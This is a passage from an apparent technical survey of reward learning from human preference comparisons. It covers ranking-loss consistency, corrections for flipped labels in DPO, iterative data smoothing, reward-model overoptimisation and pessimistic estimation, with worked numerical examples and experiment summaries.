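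- For B, the downward push from comparisons with A is 0.25 times the steepness at the gap between A and B. The upward push from comparisons with C is $0.01s$. The steepness at the gap between A and B must therefore be $0.04s$.
- The gap between A and C is wider than the gap between A and B, so by convexity the loss is no steeper there. The total downward push on C is at most $0.01s+0.5\times0.04s=0.03s$.
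- The judgements for C over A contradict the scores, so the loss on them is at least as steep as $s$. The upward push on C is at least $0.24s$.

The terms that raise and lower C's score cannot cancel, so scores in the right order cannot minimize the loss. Duchi and colleagues extend the result to losses that weight strong preferences more heavily and to losses whose margins depend on preference strength.

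In this example the mistake adds only 0.01 to the target loss, and a greedy policy would still answer with A. The mistake becomes more serious if we swap two of the percentages, so that A beats B in 1% of judgements and B beats C in 25%. The low-noise condition still holds, but the logistic fit puts B first, 2.47 above A, and a greedy policy would answer with B, which lost every direct comparison with the best answer.

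### One score for each response

This does not contradict the Fisher consistency of the logistic loss, which concerns predictors that can give every pair its own number. With the judgements above, such a predictor would put A over B, B over C and A over C. But a ranking requires one score for each response, so the gap between A and C must equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. With nine responses, eight free score differences must fit 36 pairwise log-odds. They can fit them all exactly if the Bradley–Terry model holds, but otherwise only approximately. DPO has the same restriction because its implicit reward is also a single score for each response.

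The calibration bound from the section on the logistic loss also still holds. In the original example, the best scores have a logistic risk 0.035 above that of the best pairwise predictor. The bound therefore limits the loss of accuracy to 0.27, while the actual loss is 0.01. The bound cannot guarantee zero loss of accuracy here, because every set of scores has an excess logistic risk of at least 0.035.

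The name "low-noise" can mislead because the net weights depend on both how strongly people prefer a response and how often the data compare the pair. B beats C every time, but the net weight is tiny because the two are rarely compared. The failure therefore has the same cause as in the earlier example of a misspecified Bradley–Terry model, where the mix of comparisons determined the winner. When Bradley–Terry holds, an unrestricted reward fitted with enough data on every pair gives the right order regardless of the mix of comparisons.

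### Aggregating judgements before fitting

Duchi and colleagues' remedy is to combine many judgements of the same prompt before applying a loss. For comparisons, they average the weights into $s_{ij}$ and minimise

$$\sum_{i,j}\max(0,\,s_{ij}-s_{ji})\,\phi(\alpha_i-\alpha_j).$$

Each pair now contributes only in the direction that has more weight. The change comes from cancelling opposed judgements before applying $\phi$. Averaging alone would change nothing, because the ordinary loss already depends on the data through weighted sums. In the example, the 24% of judgements for C over A disappear, and no remaining term pushes C above A or B. Duchi and colleagues prove, without assuming the low-noise condition, that this loss is consistent for any convex, non-increasing $\phi$ with a negative slope at zero, provided the average preferences have no cycles.

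Their 2010 paper proposed a simpler loss that is linear in the score gaps, with a penalty that keeps the scores from growing without limit. With a penalty of $\alpha_i^2/2$, the loss is smallest when each response's score is the sum of its net weights over the others. In the first example these scores are 0.51 for A, −0.24 for B and −0.27 for C, the right order. Duchi and colleagues report that this loss did better than conventional ranking losses in an experiment on recommendations.

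The table compares the methods on that example and on the one from the section on the logistic loss. In the latter, people preferred A to B with probability 0.51, B to C with probability 0.9 and A to C with probability 0.6, and each pair was equally common.

| Method | Example with a rare pair | Example with a narrow majority |
|---|---|---|
| Order with the lowest target loss | A, B, C | A, B, C |
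| Logistic loss on comparisons | A, C, B | B, A, C |
| Linear loss with a penalty | A, B, C | B, A, C |
| Loss on net weights after averaging | A, B, C | A, B, C |

The linear loss fails in the last column because the example violates the low-noise condition. With each pair's total weight set to 1, the net weight of A over C is 0.2, while the other two net weights add up to 0.82.

The loss on net weights gets both orders right, but it discards the strength of the preferences. If $\phi$ is the logistic loss, the net preferences are treated as unanimous, so the optimal gaps are infinite. If $\phi$ is the hinge loss, any gaps of at least 1 are optimal. Such scores can sort responses, but they are a poor reward for the penalised objective, where the size of the gaps determines how far the policy moves.

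Other forms of aggregation keep the strength of the preferences. One method that Duchi and colleagues describe scores each response by averaging its log-odds against the others, then trains the model to predict these scores. In the narrow-majority example, the scores are 0.22 for A, 1.08 for B and −1.30 for C. This is a different target, and B comes first under it because of its large win over C. Duchi and colleagues leave the designer to decide whether the aggregated scores reflect the population's judgements, and in this example that decision determines which response wins.

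Aggregation needs several judgements of each prompt. Duchi and colleagues choose a group size $k$, apply the loss to the aggregate of every possible group of $k$ judgements of the prompt, and average the results. Larger groups give a more accurate aggregate, but they overlap more, which makes the estimate less stable. For a linear model with $d$ features and $n$ judgements, their proof roughly requires $k\sqrt{d/n}$ to shrink towards zero. There are a huge number of possible groups, but each training step can use one drawn at random. If a preference dataset has only one comparison per prompt, there is nothing to aggregate, and the designer would have to pay for more judgements of each prompt.

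### The web-search experiment

Duchi and colleagues tested aggregation on data from Microsoft's Bing search engine. The dataset has 10,000 queries with about 100 results each, and each result has a relevance score and 136 features. They generated artificial comparisons by drawing a random query and two of its results, then picking the winner at random with Bradley–Terry probabilities based on the relevance scores. They then fitted linear scoring functions with two methods. One applied the logistic loss to the comparisons. The other computed average log-odds from groups of $k$ comparisons and fitted transformed versions of these averages by least squares.

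They measured the quality of each ranking by *normalised discounted cumulative gain*, which gives more weight to mistakes near the top of the list. They used between 200,000 and 1.6 million comparisons and repeated each experiment 50 times. With small groups, the logistic loss gave better rankings than aggregation. As $k$ grew, aggregation became the better method, and its advantage increased with more data. At very large $k$ the improvement levelled off and the results varied more between runs, but aggregation still beat the logistic loss. The amount of regularisation made little difference.

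The experiment is weaker evidence for the theory than it looks. The artificial judgements follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, so the logistic loss would also have put the results in the right order with unlimited data and unrestricted scores. It did worse than aggregation when the scores came from a linear model that could not represent every relevance score. The least-squares method also had an advantage because its training targets came from the formula used to evaluate the rankings. The result supports designing the loss for the target when the model is restricted, but it does not show how often the failures in the three-response examples occur in real judgements.

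### Labels for single responses

Another way around the difficulty is to collect labels for single items. *Consistent Multilabel Ranking through Univariate Loss Minimization* (Dembczyński, Kotłowski and Hüllermeier, 2012) studies a problem similar to bipartite ranking, in which each item has one of two labels. In reward learning, an annotator could mark each response to a prompt as acceptable or unacceptable. The target loss counts the pairs in which an acceptable response does not rank above an unacceptable one.

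Applying the logistic loss to score gaps between acceptable and unacceptable responses can fail here, as other researchers had already shown. Dembczyński and colleagues prove that the simpler method, applying the logistic loss to each label separately, is consistent. Their proof rests on the identity

$$P(i\text{ yes},\,j\text{ no})-P(i\text{ no},\,j\text{ yes})=P(i\text{ yes})-P(j\text{ yes}),$$

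which holds because adding the probability that both are acceptable to each term on the left leaves the difference unchanged. If all pairs count equally, the best ranking therefore sorts responses by how often people accept them, and cycles cannot occur.

Suppose people accept A 70% of the time and B 60% of the time. If everyone who accepts B also accepts A, A wins every case in which only one is acceptable. If people accept both only 30% of the time, they accept just A 40% of the time and just B 30% of the time, so A wins 57% of the cases in which only one is acceptable. A loss on pairs treats the two situations as very different preferences, even though A's net advantage is 10 percentage points in both. The loss on single labels depends only on the two acceptance rates.

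Dembczyński and colleagues also give a calibration bound. For $m$ responses and a largest pair weight of $w$, the excess ranking loss is at most $m\sqrt{mw/2}$ times the square root of the excess logistic risk. With four responses and a loss equal to the fraction of misordered pairs, $w$ is one third, and an excess logistic risk of 0.001 limits the excess ranking loss to 0.10. The practical drawback is that annotators have to apply the same standard of acceptability to every response, whereas to rank responses they only have to compare them with each other.

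## Changing the labels: corrections for errors and for rare comparisons

A designer can also keep the logistic loss and change the labels. Some labels are wrong because an annotator misread a response or clicked the wrong button. Others correctly record the annotator's preference, but the dataset has so few comparisons involving a given response that its fitted reward depends on chance. Researchers have proposed a separate correction for each problem.

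### How label errors distort a fitted reward

The usual model of error is a random flip. With probability $\varepsilon<\tfrac12$, the dataset records the opposite of the judgement that the person meant to give, whatever the prompt and responses. If people truly prefer the first response with probability $p$, the recorded labels favour it with probability

$$\tilde p=(1-\varepsilon)p+\varepsilon(1-p)=\varepsilon+(1-2\varepsilon)p.$$

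The probability after random flips is above one half exactly when $p$ is, so the flips never change which response in a pair the majority prefers. But they do shrink the fitted gaps. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, the logistic loss fits a gap of 0.57 when the true gap is 1, and 1.22 when it is 3. No fitted gap can exceed $\log(0.8/0.2)=1.39$, however much better one response is.

Flips shrink large reward gaps more than small ones, so they can reverse the order of responses that nobody compared directly. Suppose A, B, C and D have rewards 7, 6, 3 and 0, and the dataset compares A with D, B with C, and C with D. With 20% flips and unlimited data, the fitted rewards place A 1.38 above D, B 1.22 above C, and C 1.22 above D. B is therefore 2.43 above D and ranks ahead of A.

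### An unbiased loss

Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, remove this distortion with a new loss. Write $\ell(u)=-\log\sigma(u)$ for the logistic loss, where $u$ is the reward gap in favour of the response that the label names as better. The corrected loss is

$$\hat\ell(u)=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(u)-\varepsilon\,\ell(-u)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

It subtracts part of the loss that the opposite label would have caused. If the gap in favour of the truly preferred response is $u$, the recorded label gives $\hat\ell(u)$ with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and $\hat\ell(-u)$ with probability $\varepsilon$. The expected value is therefore

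$$(1-\varepsilon)\hat\ell(u)+\varepsilon\hat\ell(-u)=\frac{\big[(1-\varepsilon)^2-\varepsilon^2\big]\ell(u)+\big[\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)-\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\big]\ell(-u)}{1-2\varepsilon}=\ell(u),$$

because $(1-\varepsilon)^2-\varepsilon^2=1-2\varepsilon$. On average, noisy labels with the corrected loss give the same value as clean labels with the ordinary one. The idea comes from a 2013 paper on classification by Natarajan and others, who called it the method of unbiased estimators, as *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) recounts.

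For the logistic loss, $\ell(-u)=\ell(u)+u$, so the corrected loss simplifies to

$$\hat\ell(u)=\ell(u)-\frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}\,u.$$

The correction thus adds a constant push, of size $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$, that widens every gap in the direction of its label. With $\varepsilon=0.2$ the push is 0.33, and it stays that size even when the gap is already large in that direction, so the loss on a single judgement has no lower limit. *Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (2015) notes that corrected losses can be negative even when the original loss is positive, and *Unbiased Risk Estimators Can Mislead* (2020) links negative training loss to overfitting.

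Repeated judgements do not always prevent this. Suppose nine of ten annotators choose the same response and the designer assumes $\varepsilon=0.2$. The corrected loss then treats the probability of the true preference as $(0.9-0.2)/0.6=1.17$. Because this exceeds 1, the loss keeps falling without limit as the reward gap widens. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016) suggests a more conservative correction, which here amounts to assuming a smaller $\varepsilon$.

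The correction also has a price in variance. Given the true judgement, $\hat\ell$ takes two values that differ by $u/(1-2\varepsilon)$, so the flips add a variance of

$$\frac{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}{(1-2\varepsilon)^2}\,u^2.$$

| Flip rate $\varepsilon$ | Added variance at a gap of 1 | $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.14 | 1.6 |
| 0.2 | 0.44 | 2.8 |
| 0.3 | 1.31 | 6.3 |
| 0.4 | 6.00 | 25 |
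| 0.45 | 24.75 | 100 |

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues point out that the variance stays bounded without the division by $1-2\varepsilon$, but the expected loss then shrinks towards zero as $\varepsilon$ approaches one half, so the noise still overwhelms the signal.

### Label smoothing and the likelihood of a flip

*Label smoothing* is an older and simpler response to bad labels. It replaces a label of 1 with $1-\varepsilon$, which gives the loss

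$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(u)+\varepsilon\,\ell(-u)=\ell(u)+\varepsilon u.$$

The extra term has the opposite sign from the correction. Flips have already shrunk the gaps, and smoothing pulls every gap further towards zero, so it is biased and adds to the distortion. Its advantage is stability, because it gives a pair with a single judgement a finite gap of $\log((1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon)$, while the gap is not finite under the ordinary loss or the unbiased correction. *GRAM* (2025) likewise interprets its version of label smoothing as a Bradley–Terry model with a regularising term.

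A third loss comes from including flips in the model and using maximum likelihood. The probability of the recorded label is then $(1-\varepsilon)\sigma(u)+\varepsilon\sigma(-u)$, and the loss is its negative logarithm. The expected loss has its minimum in the right place, because the model matches the recorded frequencies exactly when $\sigma(u)=p$. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues object that this loss is biased too, and its expected value does differ from the clean loss. The table shows the fitted gaps when $\varepsilon=0.2$.

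| Loss | True gap of 1 | True gap of 3 | Pair with one judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.57 | 1.22 | Infinite |
| Label smoothing | 0.34 | 0.68 | 1.39 |
| Unbiased correction | 1 | 3 | Infinite |
| Flip likelihood | 1 | 3 | Infinite |

In *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) derive the flip likelihood, up to a constant, in a different way. They emphasise that its push fades when a label strongly contradicts the model's prediction. At a gap of −5 and $\varepsilon=0.2$, the push is 0.02, compared with 0.99 for the logistic loss and 1.33 for the unbiased correction. Labels that look like mistakes therefore have little effect on training. However, the loss is no longer convex, and a model that is confidently wrong about a pair learns very little from a correct label.

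### What the guarantee costs in data

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues prove a bound for DPO with the corrected loss. They assume Bradley–Terry preferences, a known flip rate and a policy whose log-probabilities are linear in $d$ features, up to normalisation. If the comparisons inform every direction in feature space, the shortfall in true reward relative to the best penalised policy is of the order

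$$\frac{\sqrt{\kappa}}{\gamma\,\beta\,(1-2\varepsilon)}\sqrt{\frac dn}.$$

Here $\kappa$ measures coverage, and is small if the reference policy's responses vary in all the directions in which another policy's responses might vary. The constant $\gamma$ is again the smallest slope of the logistic function over the permitted range. Flips multiply the error by $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$ and the number of comparisons needed by $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$, as in the last column of the variance table. For neural-network policies, the bound on the parameter error has a further term that does not shrink with more data.

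Any unbiased method, including this loss, needs extra comparisons to make up for flipped labels. When two responses are equally good, a comparison with flip rate $\varepsilon$ has exactly $(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times the Fisher information of a clean one, so at $\varepsilon=0.2$ it takes 2.8 noisy comparisons to match a clean one. It takes more when the responses are unequal. At the same flip rate and a true gap of 3, it takes 10.8.

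The same construction works for other losses. For IPO's squared loss, the correction only multiplies the target gap by $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$, which is the same as choosing a smaller $\beta$. A designer who tunes $\beta$ for IPO has therefore already corrected for uniform flips. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues also extend the correction to rankings, but they assume an error is equally likely to produce any other order. An annotator would then be as likely to reverse a whole ranking as to swap two neighbours, which seems implausible.

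### Experiments with flipped labels

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues first tested their loss on data that fit the flip model exactly. GPT-2 Large, a small language model from OpenAI, completed film reviews, and a sentiment classifier served as the true reward. They labelled 10,000 training pairs with the classifier, dropped pairs with nearly equal rewards, and flipped 40% of the labels at random. After 1,000 steps, DPO on clean labels had a mean reward of 0.99. On the noisy labels, the corrected loss also reached 0.99, compared with 0.88 for ordinary DPO, 0.83 for label smoothing and 0.82 for IPO. When they trained a separate reward model first, the results were 0.94 with the correction, 0.87 with smoothing and 0.78 with the ordinary loss.

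They then used Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dialogue data, whose flip rate is unknown. They tried four values of $\varepsilon$ with the corrected loss and chose 0.1. With the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the correction improved the win rate over the initial model by 51.2%, compared with 45.8% for DPO and 39.2% for smoothing. The comparison is somewhat unfair to smoothing, because they ran it with the value chosen for the correction.

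Wang and colleagues compared all of these losses on dialogue and summarisation data, with 0%, 20% or 40% of labels flipped in addition to any existing errors. They tuned each method's settings. GPT-5 judged the responses against those of the initial model, and the table gives average win rates in per cent. For the reward models, the policy's answer was the highest-scoring of 20 samples.

| Loss | Reward model, Llama 3B | Reward model, Qwen 1.7B | Direct training, Llama 3B | Direct training, Qwen 1.7B |
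|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 75.5 | 63.9 | 71.4 | 65.9 |
| Label smoothing | 75.7 | 65.0 | 70.7 | 63.6 |
| Unbiased correction | 75.7 | 65.9 | 84.7 | 74.5 |
| IPO | – | – | 81.8 | 72.0 |
| Flip likelihood | 79.4 | 70.1 | 85.9 | 79.4 |

The unbiased correction improved direct training much more than it improved reward models. This may be because choosing the best of 20 samples depends only on the order of the rewards, which uniform flips often preserve, whereas DPO also depends on the size of the gaps between them. IPO's good results fit the calculation that tuning $\beta$ corrects for flips. IPO did badly in the film-review test, possibly because its scale did not suit a flip rate of 40%.

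The correction also helped on the summarisation data with no added flips, raising the Llama model's win rate from 72.2% to 85.9%, so undoing artificial errors cannot be the whole explanation. This gain could come from correcting errors in the original labels or from a side effect of the loss on training. The strongest method in the table is also Wang and colleagues' own.

Smoothing has done better as a remedy for overconfidence. *CMI-RewardBench* (2026) trained a music reward model first on machine-made labels and then on human ones. Without smoothing, the loss on human comparisons could exceed 1.2 at the start of the second stage, compared with 0.693 for random guessing. Smoothing raised final accuracy by about 3 percentage points.

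### Unknown and uneven error rates

Comparisons of a single pair cannot reveal the error rate $\varepsilon$. If 70% of recorded labels favour a response, the true preference could be 0.7 with no errors, 0.83 with 20% errors, or unanimous with 30% errors. *Peer Loss Functions* (2019) reports that most methods need to know the error rates, and that estimating them requires clean labels, repeated labels or extra assumptions. A designer could, for instance, include some pairs with an obvious right answer and count the mistakes. Wang and colleagues cite a noise rate of 20% to 40% in real preference data, but such figures are hard to interpret because, under the Bradley–Terry model with a reward gap of 1, 27% of judgements contradict the majority even without errors. Annotators who disagree for good reasons need a different treatment, which a later section covers.

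Ray Chowdhury and colleagues recommend choosing $\varepsilon$ by accuracy on held-out comparisons. This works even if those labels contain the same flips, because a model with true accuracy $a$ has measured accuracy $\varepsilon+(1-2\varepsilon)a$, so the most accurate model still scores highest. But accuracy depends only on the order of the rewards, and a wrong $\varepsilon$ mainly affects the gaps between them. If the true flip rate is 0.1, the designer assumes 0.2, and people prefer a response with probability 0.9, the corrected loss again has no finite minimum.

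Wang and colleagues claim that their loss tolerates overestimates of the error rate, and that when rates differ between prompts, a single $\varepsilon$ above the highest rate is enough. Their proof assumes that people's true preferences are always unanimous. When people really disagree, an overestimate makes the majority look larger than it is. For example, if 70% of people prefer one response, the labels contain no errors, and $\varepsilon$ is set to 0.2, the fitted reward gap is 1.61 instead of 0.85.

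Labelling errors do more damage when they favour one kind of response. Suppose 60% of people prefer a short answer to a long one. Annotators who prefer the short answer mislabel the pair 40% of the time, perhaps because length looks like effort, and those who prefer the long answer mislabel it 10% of the time. The short answer then wins only $0.6\times0.6+0.4\times0.1=40\%$ of the recorded comparisons, so the majority is reversed even though both error rates are below one half. A version of the 2013 correction with two error rates recovers the true 60%, but the designer has to know both rates and which kind of answer each applies to.

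Other methods try to identify individual bad labels. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) lists several, including ROPO and R3M. ROPO reduces the influence of uncertain comparisons and filters out suspicious ones, while R3M treats corrupted labels as rare outliers. The paper's own method learns a weight for each comparison. All of these methods risk discarding correct but unusual judgements.

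### Less variance under a wrong preference model

A method can be robust without correcting labels at all. Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning*, address misspecification. They first train a flexible auxiliary model to predict preferences. They then fit the usual reward model with a loss made of three parts:

- the ordinary loss on the human labels;
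- minus the loss on the same pairs with labels predicted by the auxiliary model;
- plus the loss on freshly generated pairs, also with predicted labels.

If the fresh pairs come from the same policy as the original ones, the last two parts cancel on average, so the target stays the same. When the preference model is wrong, the fitted reward depends on which pairs happen to be in the data, as earlier examples showed. Adding fresh pairs averages out this variation and requires no human labour. Ye and colleagues prove that this reduces both the variance and the policy's regret when the model is wrong, but brings no gain in large samples when the model is correct.

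On the helpful-and-harmless data, judges preferred the new policy's responses to those of nine baselines between 53% of the time, which is close to a tie, and 98%, depending on the baseline. The method does not correct flipped labels, because an auxiliary model trained on them also learns to predict the flips.

### Overfitting after one pass through the data

Correct labels can also mislead when there are too few of them. Ouyang and colleagues found that the reward model's loss on held-out data can rise after one *epoch* (one pass through the training data). In *Iterative Data Smoothing*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024) study a *bandit*, a setting with one prompt and a fixed list of responses, and trace the problem to some responses being compared less often than others.

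Their example is like the one in the first section. Three responses have true rewards 1, 0 and 0, and annotators compare response 1 with response 2 a thousand times but with response 3 only once. The thousand comparisons determine the reward gap between responses 1 and 2 to within about 0.07. If rewards are unlimited, minimizing the logistic loss pushes the estimated reward of the single comparison's winner infinitely far above the loser's, so the estimated gap between responses 1 and 3 is wrong whichever wins. Response 3 wins with probability 0.269, and a greedy policy then chooses it over response 1, which is better.

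Theorem 2.2 of the paper generalizes this. For every $n$ above 500, there is a bandit with three responses in which, with probability at least 0.09, the excess logistic risk of the maximum-likelihood reward exceeds any given bound. In the proof, each comparison involves response 3 with probability $1/n$. The chance of exactly one such comparison is at least 0.36, and the chance that response 3 wins it is at least 0.26. When both happen, the greedy policy also has a regret of 1. But if the mix of comparisons stays fixed as $n$ grows, maximum likelihood converges to the true rewards.

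The theorem concerns the exact minimum of the training loss, which training would never reach. With $n=1{,}000$ and only one comparison in a thousand involving response 3, an excess risk of 1 requires a reward gap of about 1,400, and the gap grows only with the logarithm of the number of gradient steps. Real overfitting more likely comes from many rare pairs at once. Suppose a dataset has one judgement for each pair, the true gaps are all 1, and the model fits every judgement with a gap of 5. Its expected loss on fresh judgements of the same pairs is then 1.97, compared with a lowest possible loss of 0.582.

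Zhu and colleagues also explain why a short training run works well. After one gradient step from equal rewards, each response's reward is proportional to its wins minus its losses. In the example, response 1 has about 462 net wins and response 3 has at most one, so response 1 ranks first even if it lost its only comparison with response 3.

### Iterative data smoothing

Training for only one step is safe but leaves the gaps far from their true values. Iterative data smoothing is meant to allow longer training. Every comparison $i$ starts with a label $y_i$, which is 1 if the first response won and 0 if it lost. Each epoch then has two parts.

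1. Update the reward model by gradient descent with step size $\alpha$, using the current labels in the logistic loss.
2. Compute the model's predicted probability $\sigma(u_i)$ that the first response wins, and move each label towards it: $y_i\leftarrow(1-\eta)\,y_i+\eta\,\sigma(u_i)$.

The outcome for a pair depends on whether its reward gap or its labels change faster. The gradient for a pair is proportional to its number of comparisons in the data. With a thousand comparisons, the gap reaches the value that predicts the observed win rate of 73.1% before the labels have changed much. From then on, the labels that began at 1 fall towards 0.731 and those that began at 0 rise towards it, so their average stays the same and so does the gap. With one comparison, the label reaches the model's prediction before the gap has moved much, and the gap then stops changing.

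Zhu and colleagues prove part of this. If training runs long enough for a pair's reward gap to settle but stops before the labels change much, the predicted probability is close to the observed frequency. The result does not show that changing the labels helps, because the same guarantee would hold for ordinary gradient descent stopped at the same time.

### Whether the logistic loss is at fault

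Zhu and colleagues say the root cause is that the logistic loss is inadequate for such uneven datasets. To test this with the three-response example, suppose response 1 wins 731 of its thousand comparisons with response 2 and loses its only comparison with response 3. The table shows the gaps that several methods fit if trained to the end.

| Method | Response 1 minus 2 | Response 3 minus 1 | Greedy choice |
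|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic loss | 1.00 | Infinite | 3 |
| Logistic loss, rewards between −1 and 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3 |
| Squared loss | 0.46 | 1.00 | 3 |
| Label smoothing, $\varepsilon=0.1$ | 0.78 | 2.20 | 3 |
| Logistic loss with a penalty on squared rewards | 0.97 | −0.40 | 1 |

A penalty on large rewards corrects the policy's answer if it is too strong for a single judgement to overcome. The last row adds $\tfrac{0.01}{2}(r_1^2+r_2^2+r_3^2)$ to the average loss, and any weight above about 0.0015 in place of 0.01 would also put response 1 first. Replacing the logistic loss with the squared loss or bounding the rewards keeps the gap finite, but the policy still gives the wrong answer.

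For linear rewards, iterative data smoothing is in fact such a penalty. Let $x_i$ be the difference in features between the two responses of comparison $i$. Each gradient step changes the weights $\theta$ by $\alpha$ times the average of $(y_i-\sigma(u_i))\,x_i$. Each label update lowers the average of $y_ix_i$ by $\eta$ times nearly the same quantity, and so by $\eta/\alpha$ times the change in $\theta$. If $\theta$ starts at zero and the steps are small, the weights therefore follow the gradient of

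$$\frac1n\sum_i\ell_i(\theta)+\frac{\eta}{2\alpha}\,\|\theta\|^2,$$

where $\ell_i$ is the logistic loss with the original, unchanged label. With $\eta/\alpha=0.01$ the method ends at the last row of the table. Ordinary regularisation does exactly as well in this setting, and it is simpler.

This result seems to conflict with a theorem in the paper's appendix, which states that the algorithm can reach a fixed point only when all rewards are equal. But the theorem assumes that all judgements of a pair share one label, while the algorithm as described gives each judgement its own label.

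If response 3 were really the best, the penalty would still keep its reward near zero after one win, and the policy would miss it. Methods based on lower confidence bounds, the subject of the next section, have the same drawback but make it more explicit.

### Results for bandits and language models

Zhu and colleagues tested iterative data smoothing on versions of their example with 10 and 20 responses and only 60 comparisons. The step sizes were 0.01 for the rewards and 0.001 for the labels. During training, the test loss rose with maximum likelihood but fell with iterative data smoothing until it converged. As they loosened the penalty that ties the policy to the reference policy, only iterative data smoothing led to the optimal reward. A method with lower confidence bounds also failed, which they attribute to the unbounded rewards. They ran a single random seed and reported the results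 as curves, without a table.

For language models, Zhu and colleagues used the helpful-and-harmless prompts and reward models with 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. A 6-billion-parameter reward model served as the true reward and produced the labels with Bradley–Terry probabilities. Maximum likelihood began to overfit after one or two epochs, but iterative data smoothing did not. They then trained policies on the best checkpoint from each method. With maximum likelihood, the true reward began to fall within a few thousand steps (overoptimisation), while with iterative data smoothing it kept rising. On a summarisation dataset, the reward models from the two methods had similar loss and accuracy, but the policies differed clearly in true reward.

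Maximum likelihood also used its best checkpoint, so early stopping alone does not explain the difference. With a label step of 0.7, an original label keeps 30% of its weight after one epoch, 9% after two and under 3% after three, so later training relies almost entirely on the model's own earlier predictions. The equivalence with a penalty on squared weights does not cover steps this large or neural networks. Zhu and colleagues tested neither such a penalty nor fixed label smoothing, and Wang and colleagues' 2026 comparison leaves out iterative data smoothing.

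## Planning for the worst plausible reward

A reward model can be accurate on nearly every comparison and still produce a bad policy. Suppose it scores responses correctly except for one in every thousand, which is bad but gets the highest score. Only about 0.2% of random pairs contain such a response, so the flaw barely affects accuracy on held-out comparisons. But if a policy generates $n$ responses and returns the one with the highest score (*best-of-n sampling*), it returns a bad response 1% of the time with $n=10$, 63% of the time with $n=1{,}000$ and 99% of the time with $n=5{,}000$.

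Ordinary random errors have a milder effect. Suppose true rewards follow a standard normal distribution and the reward model adds independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. The errors average zero over all responses, but the best-scoring of 100 responses has an average score of 2.80 and an average true reward of 2.24. Choosing from more responses still helps in this case, because the true reward keeps rising with the score, only more slowly. The true reward falls (overoptimisation) only if the errors are worse among the responses that optimisation selects. If longer answers were better throughout the training data, for instance, the reward model may keep giving longer answers higher scores after extra length has stopped helping.

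### Measured overoptimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect under controlled conditions in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human labels would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters labelled 100,000 pairs of responses instead. The team trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these pairs. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and tracked the score from the large one, which served as the true reward.

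The true reward first rose and then fell. If $d$ is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the initial policy, the gain in true reward closely followed

$$d\,(a-b\,d)\quad\text{for best-of-n},\qquad d\,(a'-b'\log d)\quad\text{for reinforcement learning}.$$

The best-of-n curve peaks at $d=a/(2b)$ and returns to zero at twice that distance. The curve for reinforcement learning peaks at $d=e^{a'/b'-1}$ and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it then predicted the results up to $n=60{,}000$.

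Larger reward models had a smaller $b$, so their curves fell more slowly. More comparisons also helped, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance. Using four times as much data helped substantially, but going through the same data four times did not. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence.

DPO also overoptimises, even though it has no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits the GPT-4-judged win rates of policies trained by such direct methods. The exact shape of the curve is less certain for these methods, since a quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well.

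### How a small error becomes a large regret

Let $\varepsilon$ be the reward model's root-mean-square error over the reference policy's responses. If the reference policy gives a response with probability $q$, that response contributes $q$ times its squared error to $\varepsilon^2$, so its estimated reward can be wrong by as much as $\varepsilon/\sqrt q$. With $\varepsilon=0.03$ and $q=0.001$, this bound is 0.95.

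A small enough error guarantees a small regret. If every response has probability at least $q$, an error of $\varepsilon$ means that no reward is off by more than $\varepsilon/\sqrt q$, and a greedy policy's regret is at most twice that. But a language model gives most long texts a tiny probability, so no realistic training error is small compared with $\sqrt q$.

The same argument works for whole policies. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, measure how well the data cover a policy $\pi$ by

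$$\mathcal C^{\pi}=\mathbb E_{\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

This coverage coefficient is 1 for the reference policy and 1,000 for a policy that always gives a response to which the reference policy assigns probability 0.001. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the reward model's estimate of the average reward of $\pi$ is off by at most $\varepsilon\sqrt{\mathcal C^{\pi}}$.

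Now let $J(\pi)$ be the true average reward of a policy, $\hat J(\pi)$ the estimated one, $\pi^\star$ the best policy and $\hat\pi$ the policy that maximises the estimate. The regret splits into three parts:

$$J(\pi^\star)-J(\hat\pi)=\big[J(\pi^\star)-\hat J(\pi^\star)\big]+\big[\hat J(\pi^\star)-\hat J(\hat\pi)\big]+\big[\hat J(\hat\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\big].$$

The first part depends on how well the data cover the best policy. The middle part is never positive, because $\hat\pi$ maximises $\hat J$. The last part is the overestimate of the chosen policy's value, and it is the dangerous one because maximising $\hat J$ favours policies whose rewards are overestimated. A greedy method is therefore safe only if the data cover every policy it might choose. *Pessimism* removes the last part by using an estimate that is very unlikely to exceed the true value.

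### Pessimistic maximum likelihood

Zhu and colleagues turned this idea into a three-step algorithm in their 2023 paper on comparisons and rankings. The algorithm assumes Bradley–Terry preferences and a reward $\theta^\star\cdot\phi(x,y)$ that is linear in $d$ known features.

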